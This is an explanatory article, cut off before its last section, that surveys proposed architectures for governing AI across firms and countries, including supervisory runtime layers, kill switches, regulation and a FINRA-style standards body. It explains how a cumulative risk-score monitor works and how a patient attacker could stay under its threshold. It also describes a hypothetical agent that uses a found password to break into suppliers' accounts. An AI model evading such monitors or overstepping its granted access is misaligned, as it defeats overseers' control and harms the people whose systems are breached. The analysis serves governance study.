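# Civilizational-scale AI governance architectures

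## What is a civilizational-scale AI governance architecture?

A civilizational-scale AI governance architecture is a proposed standing arrangement of technical and institutional layers for governing artificial intelligence (AI) across firms and countries. Proponents want one connected system to do work now split among laws, company policies and technical standards. Nobody has built one, and most of the proposals date from 2025 and 2026. Many come from independent authors who publish without peer review.

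Civilizational-scale AI governance architectures differ from other plans for governing AI in their scope, layers and permanence. They cover many AI systems, many firms and more than one country. Their layers have separate tasks. One might establish which system is acting, another might keep records, and another might review decisions. They also operate continuously, instead of starting up after an accident or ending with a round of negotiations. A design needs all three features to count. A national licensing law is permanent but covers only one country. A firm's internal safety process may have several layers, but it covers only that firm's products. A worldwide six-month pause on training new systems would be broad enough in scope, but it would be temporary.

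"Civilizational-scale AI governance architecture" is a label that authors apply to their own work, not the name of an established field. The clearest example is *Constitutional Architecture for Civilizational Scale*, a self-published website that credits its "laws" for AI to Sheldon Salmon. Authors also use "civilizational" to mean different things. In *The Sentinel System* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide supervisor of AI systems, it describes the risks. In *Civilizational Metamaterials*, a preprint on David Orban's website, it refers to the network of decisions that a society's institutions make. Other authors want something similar but don't use the word. For example, an essay from the World Economic Forum (2025) calls for a "global architecture" that would include common principles and a "global operating system of trust". A proposal's features are therefore a better guide than its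 vocabulary to whether it belongs in this category.

### Models, agents, layers and governance

An AI model is the core of an AI system. It is a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training so that the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as text. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often using tools or other agents. Thousands of agents can use the same model, each with its own owner, instructions and permissions, so testing the model leaves much unknown about what the agents will do when they interact.

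The word "layer" comes from the study of the internet. In 2000 the legal scholar Yochai Benkler divided the internet into physical infrastructure, a logical layer of software and protocols, and the content that people see. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) applies this scheme to AI. Its infrastructure layer contains chips, data centres and cloud computing, its logical layer contains models and the protocols that connect them, and its social layer contains the applications that people and organisations use. Agents belong to both the logical and social layers because they plan and reason like models but act inside applications. Sabbah and Uziel also note that a few firms' proprietary models dominate AI's logical layer, whereas the internet's logical layer rests on open and shared standards.

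Their layers describe what exists, whereas the layers of a governance architecture divide up work. The review layer, for example, depends on the record-keeping layer doing its job. A designer has to consider both kinds of layer when deciding where in the existing stack each job should sit.

Governance is any exercise of authority, oversight and accountability, whoever carries it out. It includes the work of governments, which are state institutions that can make law and compel obedience, but also that of bodies outside the state. For example, the Internet Engineering Task Force governs by publishing the technical standards that let networks exchange data, though it isn't part of any state. The chapter *Existential Risk and Science Governance* questions the persistent view that only formal, top-down oversight can achieve governance, which it finds especially common where the risk is to human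 survival.

*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) objects that a loose definition of "governance" lets AI firms apply the word to their own safety engineering, even though they are then judging themselves. It compares this to a soccer team officiating its own match, which it does not consider refereeing at all. This usage is stricter than most writers', and it dismisses internal controls by definition, when one might prefer to judge from evidence how well they work. Still, it is useful to ask of any architecture whether the authority to judge an AI system comes from somewhere other than the system's owner.

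The architectural proposals respond mainly to fragmentation. Sabbah and Uziel's list of additions since 2024 includes a Council of Europe convention on AI, revised principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a United Nations scientific panel and a US-led pact on technology supply chains. Each instrument covers part of the stack. For example, California's law on frontier developers applies mainly to the logical layer, while the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk applications apply mainly to the social layer. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google run data centres, host models and sell applications, and Sabbah and Uziel conclude that no single national or international organisation can capture the full scope of what such firms do.

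This does not mean that the world needs a single architecture. Sabbah and Uziel themselves doubt that the United Nations could do the job, because they think it is too slow and fear it would give undue weight to non-democratic states. They prefer targeted work on making different rules compatible, starting with countries that share similar values.

### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

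Authors often describe AI governance as a "coordination problem". The term has a narrow meaning in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A design that would solve a coordination problem in this sense can fail completely in a prisoner's dilemma.

In a coordination problem, everyone gains by following the same rule. Suppose two AI firms each choose a format for recording what their agents do. The records are useful only if both firms can read them, and format X is somewhat better than format Y. In the table below, the first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's. The numbers are invented.

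| | Firm B uses X | Firm B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A uses X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Firm A expects Firm B to use X, then A does best with X, and the same holds for Y. Both outcomes where the firms match are Nash equilibria, meaning no player can do better by changing course alone. The firms may get stuck on Y, the worse format, but a credible announcement that everyone will move to X on a given date should be enough to get them to switch, since nobody would then have a reason to cheat.

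In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by breaking the rule, no matter what the other does. Suppose firms choose between testing a new system thoroughly and skipping the tests to release it sooner.

| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A skips** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A earns 5 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A earns 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. So A skips whatever B does, and B does the same for the same reason. Both earn 1, although both would have earned 3 by testing. Promising to test doesn't change this, because each firm would want the other to believe its promise and would then break it.

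Something has to change the payoffs. Suppose a supervisor imposes a penalty *p* on any firm that skips testing. Against a rival that tests, skipping now earns 5 − *p*, which is less than the 3 from testing once *p* exceeds 2. Against a rival that skips, it earns 1 − *p*, which is less than the 0 from testing once *p* exceeds 1. A guaranteed penalty above 2 makes testing the better choice in both cases. If the supervisor catches only one offender in four, the penalty has to exceed 8 to have the same expected effect, assuming firms care only about averages. Detection and punishment can replace each other up to a point, but the design needs both.

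Repetition can help sustain testing. Suppose the firms play repeatedly, and each tests until the other skips, then skips in every later round. A firm that breaks this rule gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later one, so it has no reason to break the rule if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This too works only if each firm can find out whether the other tested.

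A published standard may be enough to solve a coordination problem, but a prisoner's dilemma calls for monitoring and for someone with the power to penalize defection, and that power then needs controls of its own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Because the parties do not trust each other, verification is a key part of the agreement.

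In real cases, each party's payoffs are seldom known. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for six months. Sawaf recounts that no provider paused. A prisoner's dilemma would explain this, since each firm might have welcomed a general pause but feared pausing alone. But the firms would also have kept training if they thought a pause unnecessary, and in that case a promise that others would pause too would not have changed their decision.

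A bad equilibrium does not show which game is being played either, since both games have one. *Civilizational Metamaterials*, the preprint on Orban's site, describes institutions that all wait because whoever moves first gets exploited by unverified claims, a result it calls "individually rational but collectively catastrophic". In its example, an environmental agency used to receive 200 impact assessments a year and spent about 40 analyst-hours verifying each. Consultants with AI then submit 2,000 a year of similar apparent quality, which would raise the load from 8,000 hours to 80,000 while the staff stays roughly the same size. Which game the agency is in depends on whether it would still hold back if it were sure that everyone else was checking properly. If it would, it is in a prisoner's dilemma and needs more than reassurance.

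Much of the literature conflates the two. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which counts some AI systems as "societal actors", recasts AI policy as a coordination problem among four actors "with competing interests and asymmetric capabilities". The narrow sense of "coordination problem" excludes competing interests. The preprint also raises the problem of how to prevent enterprises and AI systems from co-opting the regulators, which no common standard would solve.

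### Civ 2.0

*Civ 2.0* (Nossal, 2026) offers the widest proposal of this kind. Nossal argues in this working paper, which he deposited in an Indiana University repository in January 2026, that humanity's survival once depended on production and innovation but now depends mainly on coordination. He holds that political and economic institutions, which developed in a fragmented and competitive world, are structurally unable to manage climate destabilisation, arms races, systemic inequality and globally networked technologies. He calls the present order "Civ 1.0" and considers it to be in terminal decline. In his view, humanity will either make the transition to a new order or fail the next "Great Filter", a hypothetical barrier that stops most life from developing into a lasting civilization.

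Nossal's remedy is an AI-mediated governance architecture that would align global decision-making with the health of the biosphere and equitable human flourishing. He draws on systems theory, political philosophy and development studies, and sketches scenarios in which the new order might replace the present one. His abstract describes a design that is broad in scope and permanent, but it doesn't specify the architecture's layers or other parts, or explain how a decision would move from proposal to execution.

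The abstract also doesn't say who would hold power, which depends on what "mediated" means. If the AI only forecasts the consequences of each option and helps negotiators understand one another, governments still make the decisions. Two states in an arms race would then be as tempted to defect as before, though better informed. If the AI instead allocates resources or binds states to its conclusions, it could change those incentives. But whoever trains the system, sets its objectives or can switch it off would then have authority over every government on Earth, and the proposal would need to explain how to hold that party accountable.

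The evidence is conceptual, and Nossal's abstract reports no experiment, simulation or pilot. It claims that the transition is already underway but gives no measure for distinguishing this from the ordinary spread of AI tools through government offices.

### The Cognitive Senate Architecture

Manuel-Devadoss and Johnson (2026) posted their design, *Cognitive Senate Architecture*, in May 2026 on Technical Disclosure Commons, a site where inventors publish their ideas, commonly to keep others from patenting them. They expect separate AI models that answer one prompt at a time and keep nothing afterwards to be replaced by billions of autonomous reasoning entities that run continuously, negotiate, share memories and compete for resources across the planet. The main technical challenge would then be to keep these entities coherent despite conflicting objectives, uncertain information, limited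 energy, and shifting social norms and geopolitics. In their view, present architectures fail because they treat intelligence as a sequence of independent computations.

The proposed architecture is a "constitutional multi-agent operating system" with six parts. Persistent cognitive runtimes would keep agents running between tasks. Presumably, "holographic memory fabrics" would give the agents a shared, distributed memory, and semantic communication protocols would give them a common way to exchange meanings. Adaptive constitutional governance kernels would apply the rules, much as the kernel in an ordinary computer is the core program that controls what other programs may do. A macroeconomic allocation system would divide scarce computing resources among the agents, and temporal world-state simulators would project how events might unfold. The abstract does not define these parts, so these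 descriptions follow the usual meanings of the words.

The comparison with an operating system shows both the appeal of the idea and its main difficulty. An operating system can allocate memory and stop one program from corrupting another because it has privileged control of a machine that somebody administers. Agents belonging to rival firms and hostile states run on machines with different administrators. No kernel would have privilege over all of them unless their owners granted it, and an owner who expects to gain by breaking the rules has a reason to refuse. Manuel-Devadoss and Johnson describe a system for coordination, but this problem is more like the one in the second table.

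The abstract also leaves open who would hold power. "Senate" suggests a deliberating body, but the abstract does not say who would sit in it, who would write the constitution, or whether a human institution could overrule the kernels. The governance is "adaptive", so its rules would change over time. The abstract does not explain how they would be amended, which is a more serious omission than it would be for a fixed set of rules.

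Manuel-Devadoss and Johnson report no prototype or test in their abstract, and the population of billions of agents they design for does not yet exist. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that counted more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700 were active in the period studied. A population in the billions would be more than ten thousand times the size of that active group. The forecast may still prove right, but nothing observed at the present scale shows that a design of this type would work with billions of agents.

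The two proposals share a label but differ in what they would govern. Nossal would use AI to govern humanity, while Manuel-Devadoss and Johnson would govern AI, using a system that also simulates human civilization over long periods. It helps to check early which of these an author means by "civilizational governance."

### Three families of design

The more specific proposals fall into three families. The first is a supervisory layer, such as the Sentinel System, that would monitor AI systems from every developer as they run and intervene when necessary. The second, which includes Ruan's proposal, would build rules and institutions into the open networks where agents belonging to different owners interact. The third is a federation that would use open protocols to join small AI systems run by local institutions, as Stanger (2026) proposes in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution.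 It’s being written without us*.

Proponents distinguish each family of architectures from something familiar. They say a supervisory layer differs from regulation because it would act on a system while it runs, whereas regulators mostly depend on providers' reports or act after harm has occurred. They say rules for networks differ from single-model safety because interacting agents can produce behaviour that nobody designed into any one of them. They also say a federation differs from a corporate platform because no single company would control it and users could leave with their data.

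These contrasts are less sharp than they sound. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes universal rules, with regional norms and industry standards beneath them. It would enforce them through treaties under the United Nations, regional agreements and memoranda between regulators. This proposal has the scope, tiers and permanence of an architecture, but it is also plainly regulation.

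Several authors present their designs as additions to existing tools. Ruan calls current frameworks necessary building blocks. Ghadamian, in a working paper on how institutions come to rely on machine judgements, accepts that model safety and regulatory compliance are necessary, but argues that they assume a stable human authority, which erodes as people delegate more of their thinking. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), which extends governance to finance, infrastructure and labour, also treats the principles of responsible AI as essential. Nossal, who expects existing institutions to fail, is much further from this position than the others.

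### How to weigh the literature

Works on this subject vary widely in how much they have been checked. In peer-reviewed work, outside specialists have examined the argument before publication. The treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues appears in the conference proceedings of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where reviewers normally select the papers. This gives some assurance about the quality of the reasoning, but not that the United States and China would sign the treaty.

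A preprint is a paper released before peer review, or without it. Preprints vary widely in quality, and the host's name is a poor guide to it. *The Sentinel System* is on a Cambridge University Press site, with a notice that the publisher had not peer-reviewed it when it was posted. According to its abstract, it includes no experimental results. The library record for Civ 2.0 lists it as a working paper, which is a similar status.

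Preprints can still offer something to check. *Constitutional OS* (2026), which describes a formal system of rules for AI, comes with four theorems, open-source code and 187 software tests. Outsiders can run the tests and look for gaps in the proofs, which makes it much easier to evaluate than a bare outline. But the theorems hold only under their assumptions, the tests show only that the program behaves as its author intended in the cases tried, and neither shows whether a rival firm would install it.

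Essays such as Stanger's in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* are edited and draw on real cases, but they are meant to persuade, and their cases are selected for that purpose. Self-published manifestos have had no outside check. One of these, *Governance Models*, declares that governance exists "to coordinate, not dominate", which is a clear statement of values but not evidence that any institution can achieve this.

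*The Planetary Compiler* (2026), a self-published proposal to treat civilization as a programmable, safety-critical system, is usefully open about its status. It is tagged "speculative" and requires a demonstration of executable constitutional constraints against simulated policy proposals before it can be promoted from that status. This is a weak test, because simulated proposals leave out lobbying and evasion. But it gives readers a specific result to look for next, which the abstracts of Civ 2.0 and the Cognitive Senate Architecture do not.

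## How does a supervisory layer over all AI systems differ from regulation?

A supervisory layer acts on an AI system while it runs, whereas regulation acts on the company behind the system, through duties, inspections and penalties that a court can enforce. The layer checks what the system is about to do and can hold the action back, so it could step in far sooner than a regulator. But it has no authority over a company that declines to connect to it, and its proponents have not yet explained where that authority would come from.

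### The Sentinel System

*The Sentinel System*, a January 2026 preprint, proposes a neutral supervisor above "any AI model, agent, or pipeline", whoever built it. Its abstract lists six parts without explaining how they work, so the account below is based on how such techniques normally work.

Most of the design depends on behavioural inspection. An inspector reads a system's inputs, outputs and requests to use tools, such as sending an email or running a program, and compares them with what the system is allowed to do. This works even if the owner keeps the model's internals secret, but it misses any plan that has not yet shown up in the system's behaviour.

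Cryptographic auditing would keep the records. Usually, a program computes a short code from each entry and stores it in the next one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of codes that follows. Anomaly detection would look for unusual behaviour, including behaviour that no rule forbids. For example, if a bookkeeping agent that normally opens about 40 files a day opens 9,000, it may be stealing data or closing the year's accounts. The detector can only flag the activity for people to check, and they have time to check a limited number of cases.

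Ethical enforcement would presumably hold systems to standards beyond the law. The stated aim is AI "aligned with human values", but the abstract does not specify whose values or who would turn them into rules. Legal certification would attest that a system complies with laws such as the EU AI Act, and the proposal would automate compliance. A private body's certificate has legal force only if the law recognises that body; otherwise, it is at most evidence that a company took some care.

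The last part is an external kill switch. To work from outside the company, the switch has to control something the system needs, such as its servers, its network connection or the passwords it uses to reach other systems. Cancelling an agent's passwords would stop it from making payments but leave the model running, while shutting down one data centre would not affect a copy of the model in another. Whoever holds the switch could also shut down a hospital's system by mistake or use the switch deliberately against a rival.

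The January preprint reported no experiments, but a second preprint on *The Sentinel System*, posted in May 2026, describes a first working version and claims a controlled experiment. In this version, a decision layer assigns a risk level to each action a model proposes, then allows, modifies or blocks it. The experiment compared judging each action separately with judging the whole sequence. The first method could classify single actions correctly but missed gradual escalation, which the second caught early.

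An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the layer gives each action a risk score *r* and keeps a running total *R*, which fades by a fifth at every step:

*R*(now) = 0.8 × *R*(before) + *r*

The layer blocks any single action that scores above 0.5 and any action that takes the total above 1. If an agent attempts five actions that score 0.3 each, the first four bring the total to 0.30, 0.54, 0.73 and 0.89. The layer blocks the fifth because it would bring the total to 1.01, although each action scores well below 0.5. But if every action scores 0.2, the total approaches 1 and never passes it, so a patient attacker who knows the settings can continue indefinitely. A lower limit would catch this attacker but would also block more harmless work.

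The May abstract gives no figures, so it doesn't show how many sequences the experiment included or how often the layer blocked something harmless. Both numbers matter for a system meant to supervise all AI. Neither the May preprint nor the January one has been peer reviewed.

### The case for an outside judge

Sentinel's designers assume that the supervisor should be independent, while Sawaf argues for it at length. He places threats on a spectrum from contained to broad harm and marks three points. Near the contained end, a user believes a false answer or receives a harmful one. Around the middle, people deliberately misuse a system, for example to spread disinformation. At the broad end, an AI agent takes a consequential action that no human has authorised. He holds that governance has to work at every point at once, and that success at one point does not make up for failure at another.

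Sawaf then argues that every current approach relies on the provider's cooperation. Under company safety policies, the provider sets the danger thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether to release the model. Regulators learn about a system largely from what its provider reports. He considers a proposal by Fryer to offer firms a menu of regulatory burdens, designed so that each firm does best by choosing honestly. But a firm can refuse the menu, and even an honest firm can't disclose a fault it hasn't noticed.

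This dependence becomes more harmful as the threats grow. A provider usually knows about false answers and has commercial reasons to reduce them, but it may not know that somebody has hijacked its model. Sawaf notes that if a system acts on its own, there may be no cooperating party to rely on. He concludes that the function that judges an AI system cannot be part of that system or controlled by its operator.

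Sawaf also argues on technical grounds that when a system drifts, its judgement of itself drifts too. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 requests, and a checker misses one dangerous answer in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one request in 1,000 produces a dangerous answer that gets through. If the checker is the same model and has the same blind spot, it may miss every dangerous answer, and the rate goes back up to one in 100.

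The argument is sound for a model that grades its own work, but it doesn't show that the checker needs a different owner. A company can train a separate checker on different data, and an outside body can buy one that shares the original model's flaws. Ownership matters more for incentives. Sawaf cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's safety staff warned about a plan to let age-verified users generate adult content, and that the company went ahead. The staff lacked the power to stop the plan. Sawaf offers this single report as an illustration, not as evidence.

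Sawaf proposes a "discrete judgment intermediate", a layer between an AI system and its users. Each prompt would pass through the layer before reaching the system, and each response or action would pass through it before taking effect. A body independent of the operator would run the layer, governments would write its substantive rules, and outsiders could inspect its decisions. Sawaf leaves open which bodies would run it, what would give them authority and how countries would coordinate. He thinks these questions can be answered once people accept that the judge must be separate.

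Sawaf writes that "partial coverage is not coverage", yet his design covers only connected systems and leaves models that run locally to "software distribution and terms of use". That exception is growing. Stanger describes a chip for ordinary laptops, announced in May 2026, that can run a model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A layer between the system and its users would also miss much of what happens inside the company, such as training and testing.

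### How would the layer get access?

Sawaf supports his case with existing institutions that are independent of those they judge. Courts do not answer to the government whose conduct they review. Financial auditors cannot be employees of the firm they audit. Bank supervisors determine whether a bank has enough capital, and the US Food and Drug Administration evaluates clinical trials itself.

Drug regulators and bank supervisors are good precedents for independent oversight, but they are also examples of regulation. A drug company hands over its trial data because it can't legally sell the drug otherwise, and a bank admits its supervisors because it would lose its licence if it refused. These precedents therefore don't show that an outside supervisory layer could work without a law requiring companies to give it access.

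Without a law requiring AI providers to connect to the supervisory layer, a provider could connect voluntarily but disconnect when the layer became inconvenient, which is the weakness Sawaf finds in existing arrangements. Large customers could give providers a commercial reason to stay connected by insisting on the layer. A bank, for example, might refuse any AI agent's payment request that lacked the layer's digital signature. But customers who cared less would go to a cheaper provider with no supervisor. Cloud companies could also require everyone who rents their machines to use the layer, but the largest of them also host models, so the supervisor would depend on some of the firms it was meant to supervise.

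Even a willing provider would have to do much of the work of connecting its agents to the supervisory layer. The layer must sit in the channel that carries an agent's traffic to read it, and can be sure of blocking an action only if the agent has no other route. Only the provider knows the whole system well enough to give that assurance, so somebody else must be able to inspect the connection and penalise a provider that leaves a gap. This again requires legal power, and the problem is harder if a state refuses to grant it.

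Part of the difficulty is that "cooperation" can mean either doing a favour or obeying an order. Sawaf writes that the EU AI Act ends where the provider's cooperation ends, but the Act still applies to a provider that stops answering the authorities. That provider has broken the law and can expect a penalty.

### What regulation has

Regulation starts from jurisdiction, the recognised authority to make rules for particular people and places. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 documents on AI from international and European bodies, of which the EU AI Act was the only binding regulation. The Act applies directly to private companies without further national law, and people can rely on it in national courts. It also applies to companies outside the EU when the results of their systems affect people inside it. The recommendations of the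 Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and of UNESCO, by contrast, are political commitments by governments. As of March 2026, no signatory had ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

The Act also lets regulators compel and fine providers, and lets providers appeal. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, including through its source code, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers took effect in August 2026.

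This weakens Sawaf's claim that regulators can examine a system only through the provider's reports. His objection about speed still holds, because the Commission evaluates a model from time to time and does not see an agent's actions before they happen.

American law had no equivalent in December 2026, and the federal proposals for compulsory testing and audits had not become law. Several states have acted, as Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and notify the state of critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028.

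Two of those proposals contain a form of kill switch. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their own systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents. Companies would still operate the switch under that bill, whereas Sentinel would give it to an outside body. The FRONTIER Act may still change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that one of the bill's authors was rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict.

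For now, federal policy relies mostly on voluntary commitments. A June 2026 executive order set up a scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page.

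The Accord also has layers of oversight. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the signatories agreed to controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that those controls work, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review the audits and enforce repairs. Only the auditors come from outside the company. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

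A signatory to the Accord is still subject to older laws. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies and is expected to compel testimony and documents. A company that publicly promised audits and never held them might face a charge of deception, which would give the promise some legal effect even though the Accord provides for none.

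### From a law to a certificate

A duty to make AI "safe" or "fair" is of little use until someone can test whether a system meets it. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) sets out the steps from the duty to the test. Governments and international organisations make the laws. Standards organisations turn each law into detailed requirements, then define procedures for checking compliance. Researchers and industry build the measuring tools, and developers and auditors carry out the certification.

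In Agarwal and Nene's example, a law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard defines fairness, a procedure sets out how to assess it, a tool measures it, and a certificate records that the system passed. A gap at any step weakens the steps after it. Agarwal and Nene point out that the EU AI Act may require a fairness assessment without specifying the method or the benchmark, so two assessors could disagree about the same system. They found AI incident reporting even less developed. Most jurisdictions had no legal duty to report incidents, no common way to classify them, no standard procedure and no certification.

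Sentinel's "legal certification" would need all of this before its software could check anything. If the law doesn't specify how much bias is too much, whoever configures the software decides. The scheme also leaves Sawaf's question open, since it lists developers among those responsible for certification. A certificate describes a system as it was when it was tested, but an agent's instructions and tools may change the next day. A runtime layer could help by checking whether the system still behaves as it did when it passed.

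### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that would be something between a voluntary pact and a government regulator. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models this body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by the securities industry, that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

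The new body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The models would be tested for signs of deception and for whether they can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger warranted it. Industry would provide most of the funding, and independent experts and open-source representatives would sit on the board.

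Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that three days after his essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. A draft executive order circulated inside the administration, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that work on it had stalled.

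Stanger considers the proposal far better than the improvised interventions of 2026 but makes two objections. The first draws on Facebook's Oversight Board, a kind of supreme court for content decisions, which the company created in 2020 and eventually funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. Stanger concludes that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review, and she thinks the FINRA model has this flaw by design.

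The comparison with the Oversight Board fits the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan much better than it fits FINRA, because no government agency backed the Oversight Board. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a supervised body of this type as having compulsory membership, rules with the force of law, and a government agency that can veto or direct what it does. The SEC can add or delete FINRA's rules, and a broker who dislikes those rules cannot dissolve FINRA.

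Thomas's design, published in July, some weeks before Stanger's essay, already addresses much of the worry about industry control. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, as they do on FINRA's, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A candidate would need a majority of both the industry members and the independent members. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. The supervising agency could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one, and could punish violations directly. These measures would reduce the industry's influence, although developers would still help write the rules that apply to them.

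Thomas also finds a large gap in the plans circulating at the time, which describe tests before release but not who would check compliance afterwards or what would happen if a developer disputed a result. Under his plan, the body's staff would audit developers throughout a model's life, even if the company used the model only internally. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. He considers legislation essential because only a statute can make membership compulsory and the rules binding.

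He raises a legal point that also matters for Sentinel. American constitutional doctrine limits the power Congress can give private bodies, so a self-regulating organisation's rules take effect only with government approval. A private global supervisor with legal power to halt AI systems in the United States would presumably face the same limit. It would need an American agency above it, and probably a counterpart in every other country, so it would no longer be very independent of governments.

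Stanger's other objection is harder to answer within the FINRA model. A system could pass every test for deception and bioweapons and still reach the public through a service that doesn't let users take their data elsewhere or have a say in its rules. Thomas designs a body to prevent catastrophes, and none of its powers addresses this problem. A standards body could in principle test whether users can move their data, but neither Hassabis nor Thomas proposes this.

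### One breach in three countries

Suppose that in December 2026 a shipping company uses an AI agent from an American provider. The agent is only allowed to read invoices and draft payments. While looking for a missing invoice, it finds a password in an old email. It uses the password to enter the accounts of three suppliers, one in Lyon, one in Chicago and one in a country with no law on AI, and copies their bank details. This example is hypothetical, but in July 2026 a large number of AI agents did gain unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

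| | Supervisory layer | Lyon | Chicago | Country with no AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who detects it?** | The layer, if the agent's traffic passes through it | The provider, the shipping company or the supplier | The same | The same |
| **Who may stop it?** | The layer's operator | The provider, a court, or the Commission by requesting a restriction or recall | The provider or a court | The provider, or a court that can reach it |
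| **Who pays?** | No rule | The provider, if the Commission fines it; a court decides the supplier's losses | Whoever a court holds liable | Whoever a local court holds liable |
| **Who hears the appeal?** | No named body | The EU's Court of Justice for a fine, national courts for a lawsuit | State or federal courts | Local courts |

A working layer might prevent the breach. When the agent asks to log in to the supplier's system in Lyon, the layer finds no such permission and blocks the request. If the agent then tries Chicago, its score is already higher. Unlike any regulator, the layer can use one decision rule to protect all three suppliers, including the one whose government has passed no law.

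Now suppose the layer is wrong because nobody updated the list of permissions after the suppliers agreed to share their accounts, and the shipping company loses a day's business. Under Sawaf's design, outsiders could inspect the decision and confirm the mistake. But he doesn't name a body that could order compensation, and neither Sentinel abstract mentions one.

The law applies later but offers more options. In Lyon, the supplier can sue for its losses. The Commission can investigate the provider, but a single break-in does not prove a violation of the AI Act. To fine the provider, the Commission would have to show that the provider intentionally or negligently failed in one of its duties, such as the duty to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models. The supplier would not receive the fine.

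In Chicago, the Illinois audits are more than a year away. California's law may require the provider to report the incident, if the provider is a large developer and the incident counts as critical. The Federal Trade Commission could open an investigation. No federal AI statute lets an official order a halt, but Thomas recounts that earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable a model called Fable 5, and that informal negotiations later ended the restriction. Under Thomas's scheme, the standards body's examiners would handle the breach and could order extra tests, and the supervising agency could suspend the model if the violation were grave.

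The third supplier has the least protection. It can sue at home under ordinary law, but it may win and collect nothing if the provider has no office or property there.

The EU could close part of the gap by requiring every provider in its market to connect to an approved layer. European law would then provide the legal force and the right of appeal that the present designs lack. But the agent serves all three suppliers through one connection, so a mistaken block would also interrupt its work in Chicago, and the supplier there would probably have to challenge the block in a European court.

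## Why would safe individual models not be enough?

Safe individual models would not be enough if AI agents can together cause harm that none would cause alone. Several researchers therefore propose rules for the networks in which agents interact. Those rules would still depend on the agents themselves, because an agent capable of serious harm may also be capable of evading them.

### What single-model safety covers

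Single-model safety means training, evaluating and monitoring one model at a time. In training, the developer rewards answers that people prefer or that fit a written set of principles, and sometimes also rewards each step of the model's reasoning. In evaluation, testers measure what the model can do and try to make it misbehave. In monitoring, people or other programs read what the model writes as it works, including the chain of thought in which it reasons towards an answer.

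Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that most of these methods assume a single institution builds, tests and repairs one powerful system. That assumption suits a chatbot better than it suits an agent that deals with agents from forty other companies, because no developer can test every combination. A hundred kinds of agent can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

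*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses road safety as a comparison. Road safety depends on driver training, but also on traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that govern how drivers interact. Two careful drivers can still collide at a junction if they have no rule for who goes first.

### How acceptable agents can form an unacceptable group

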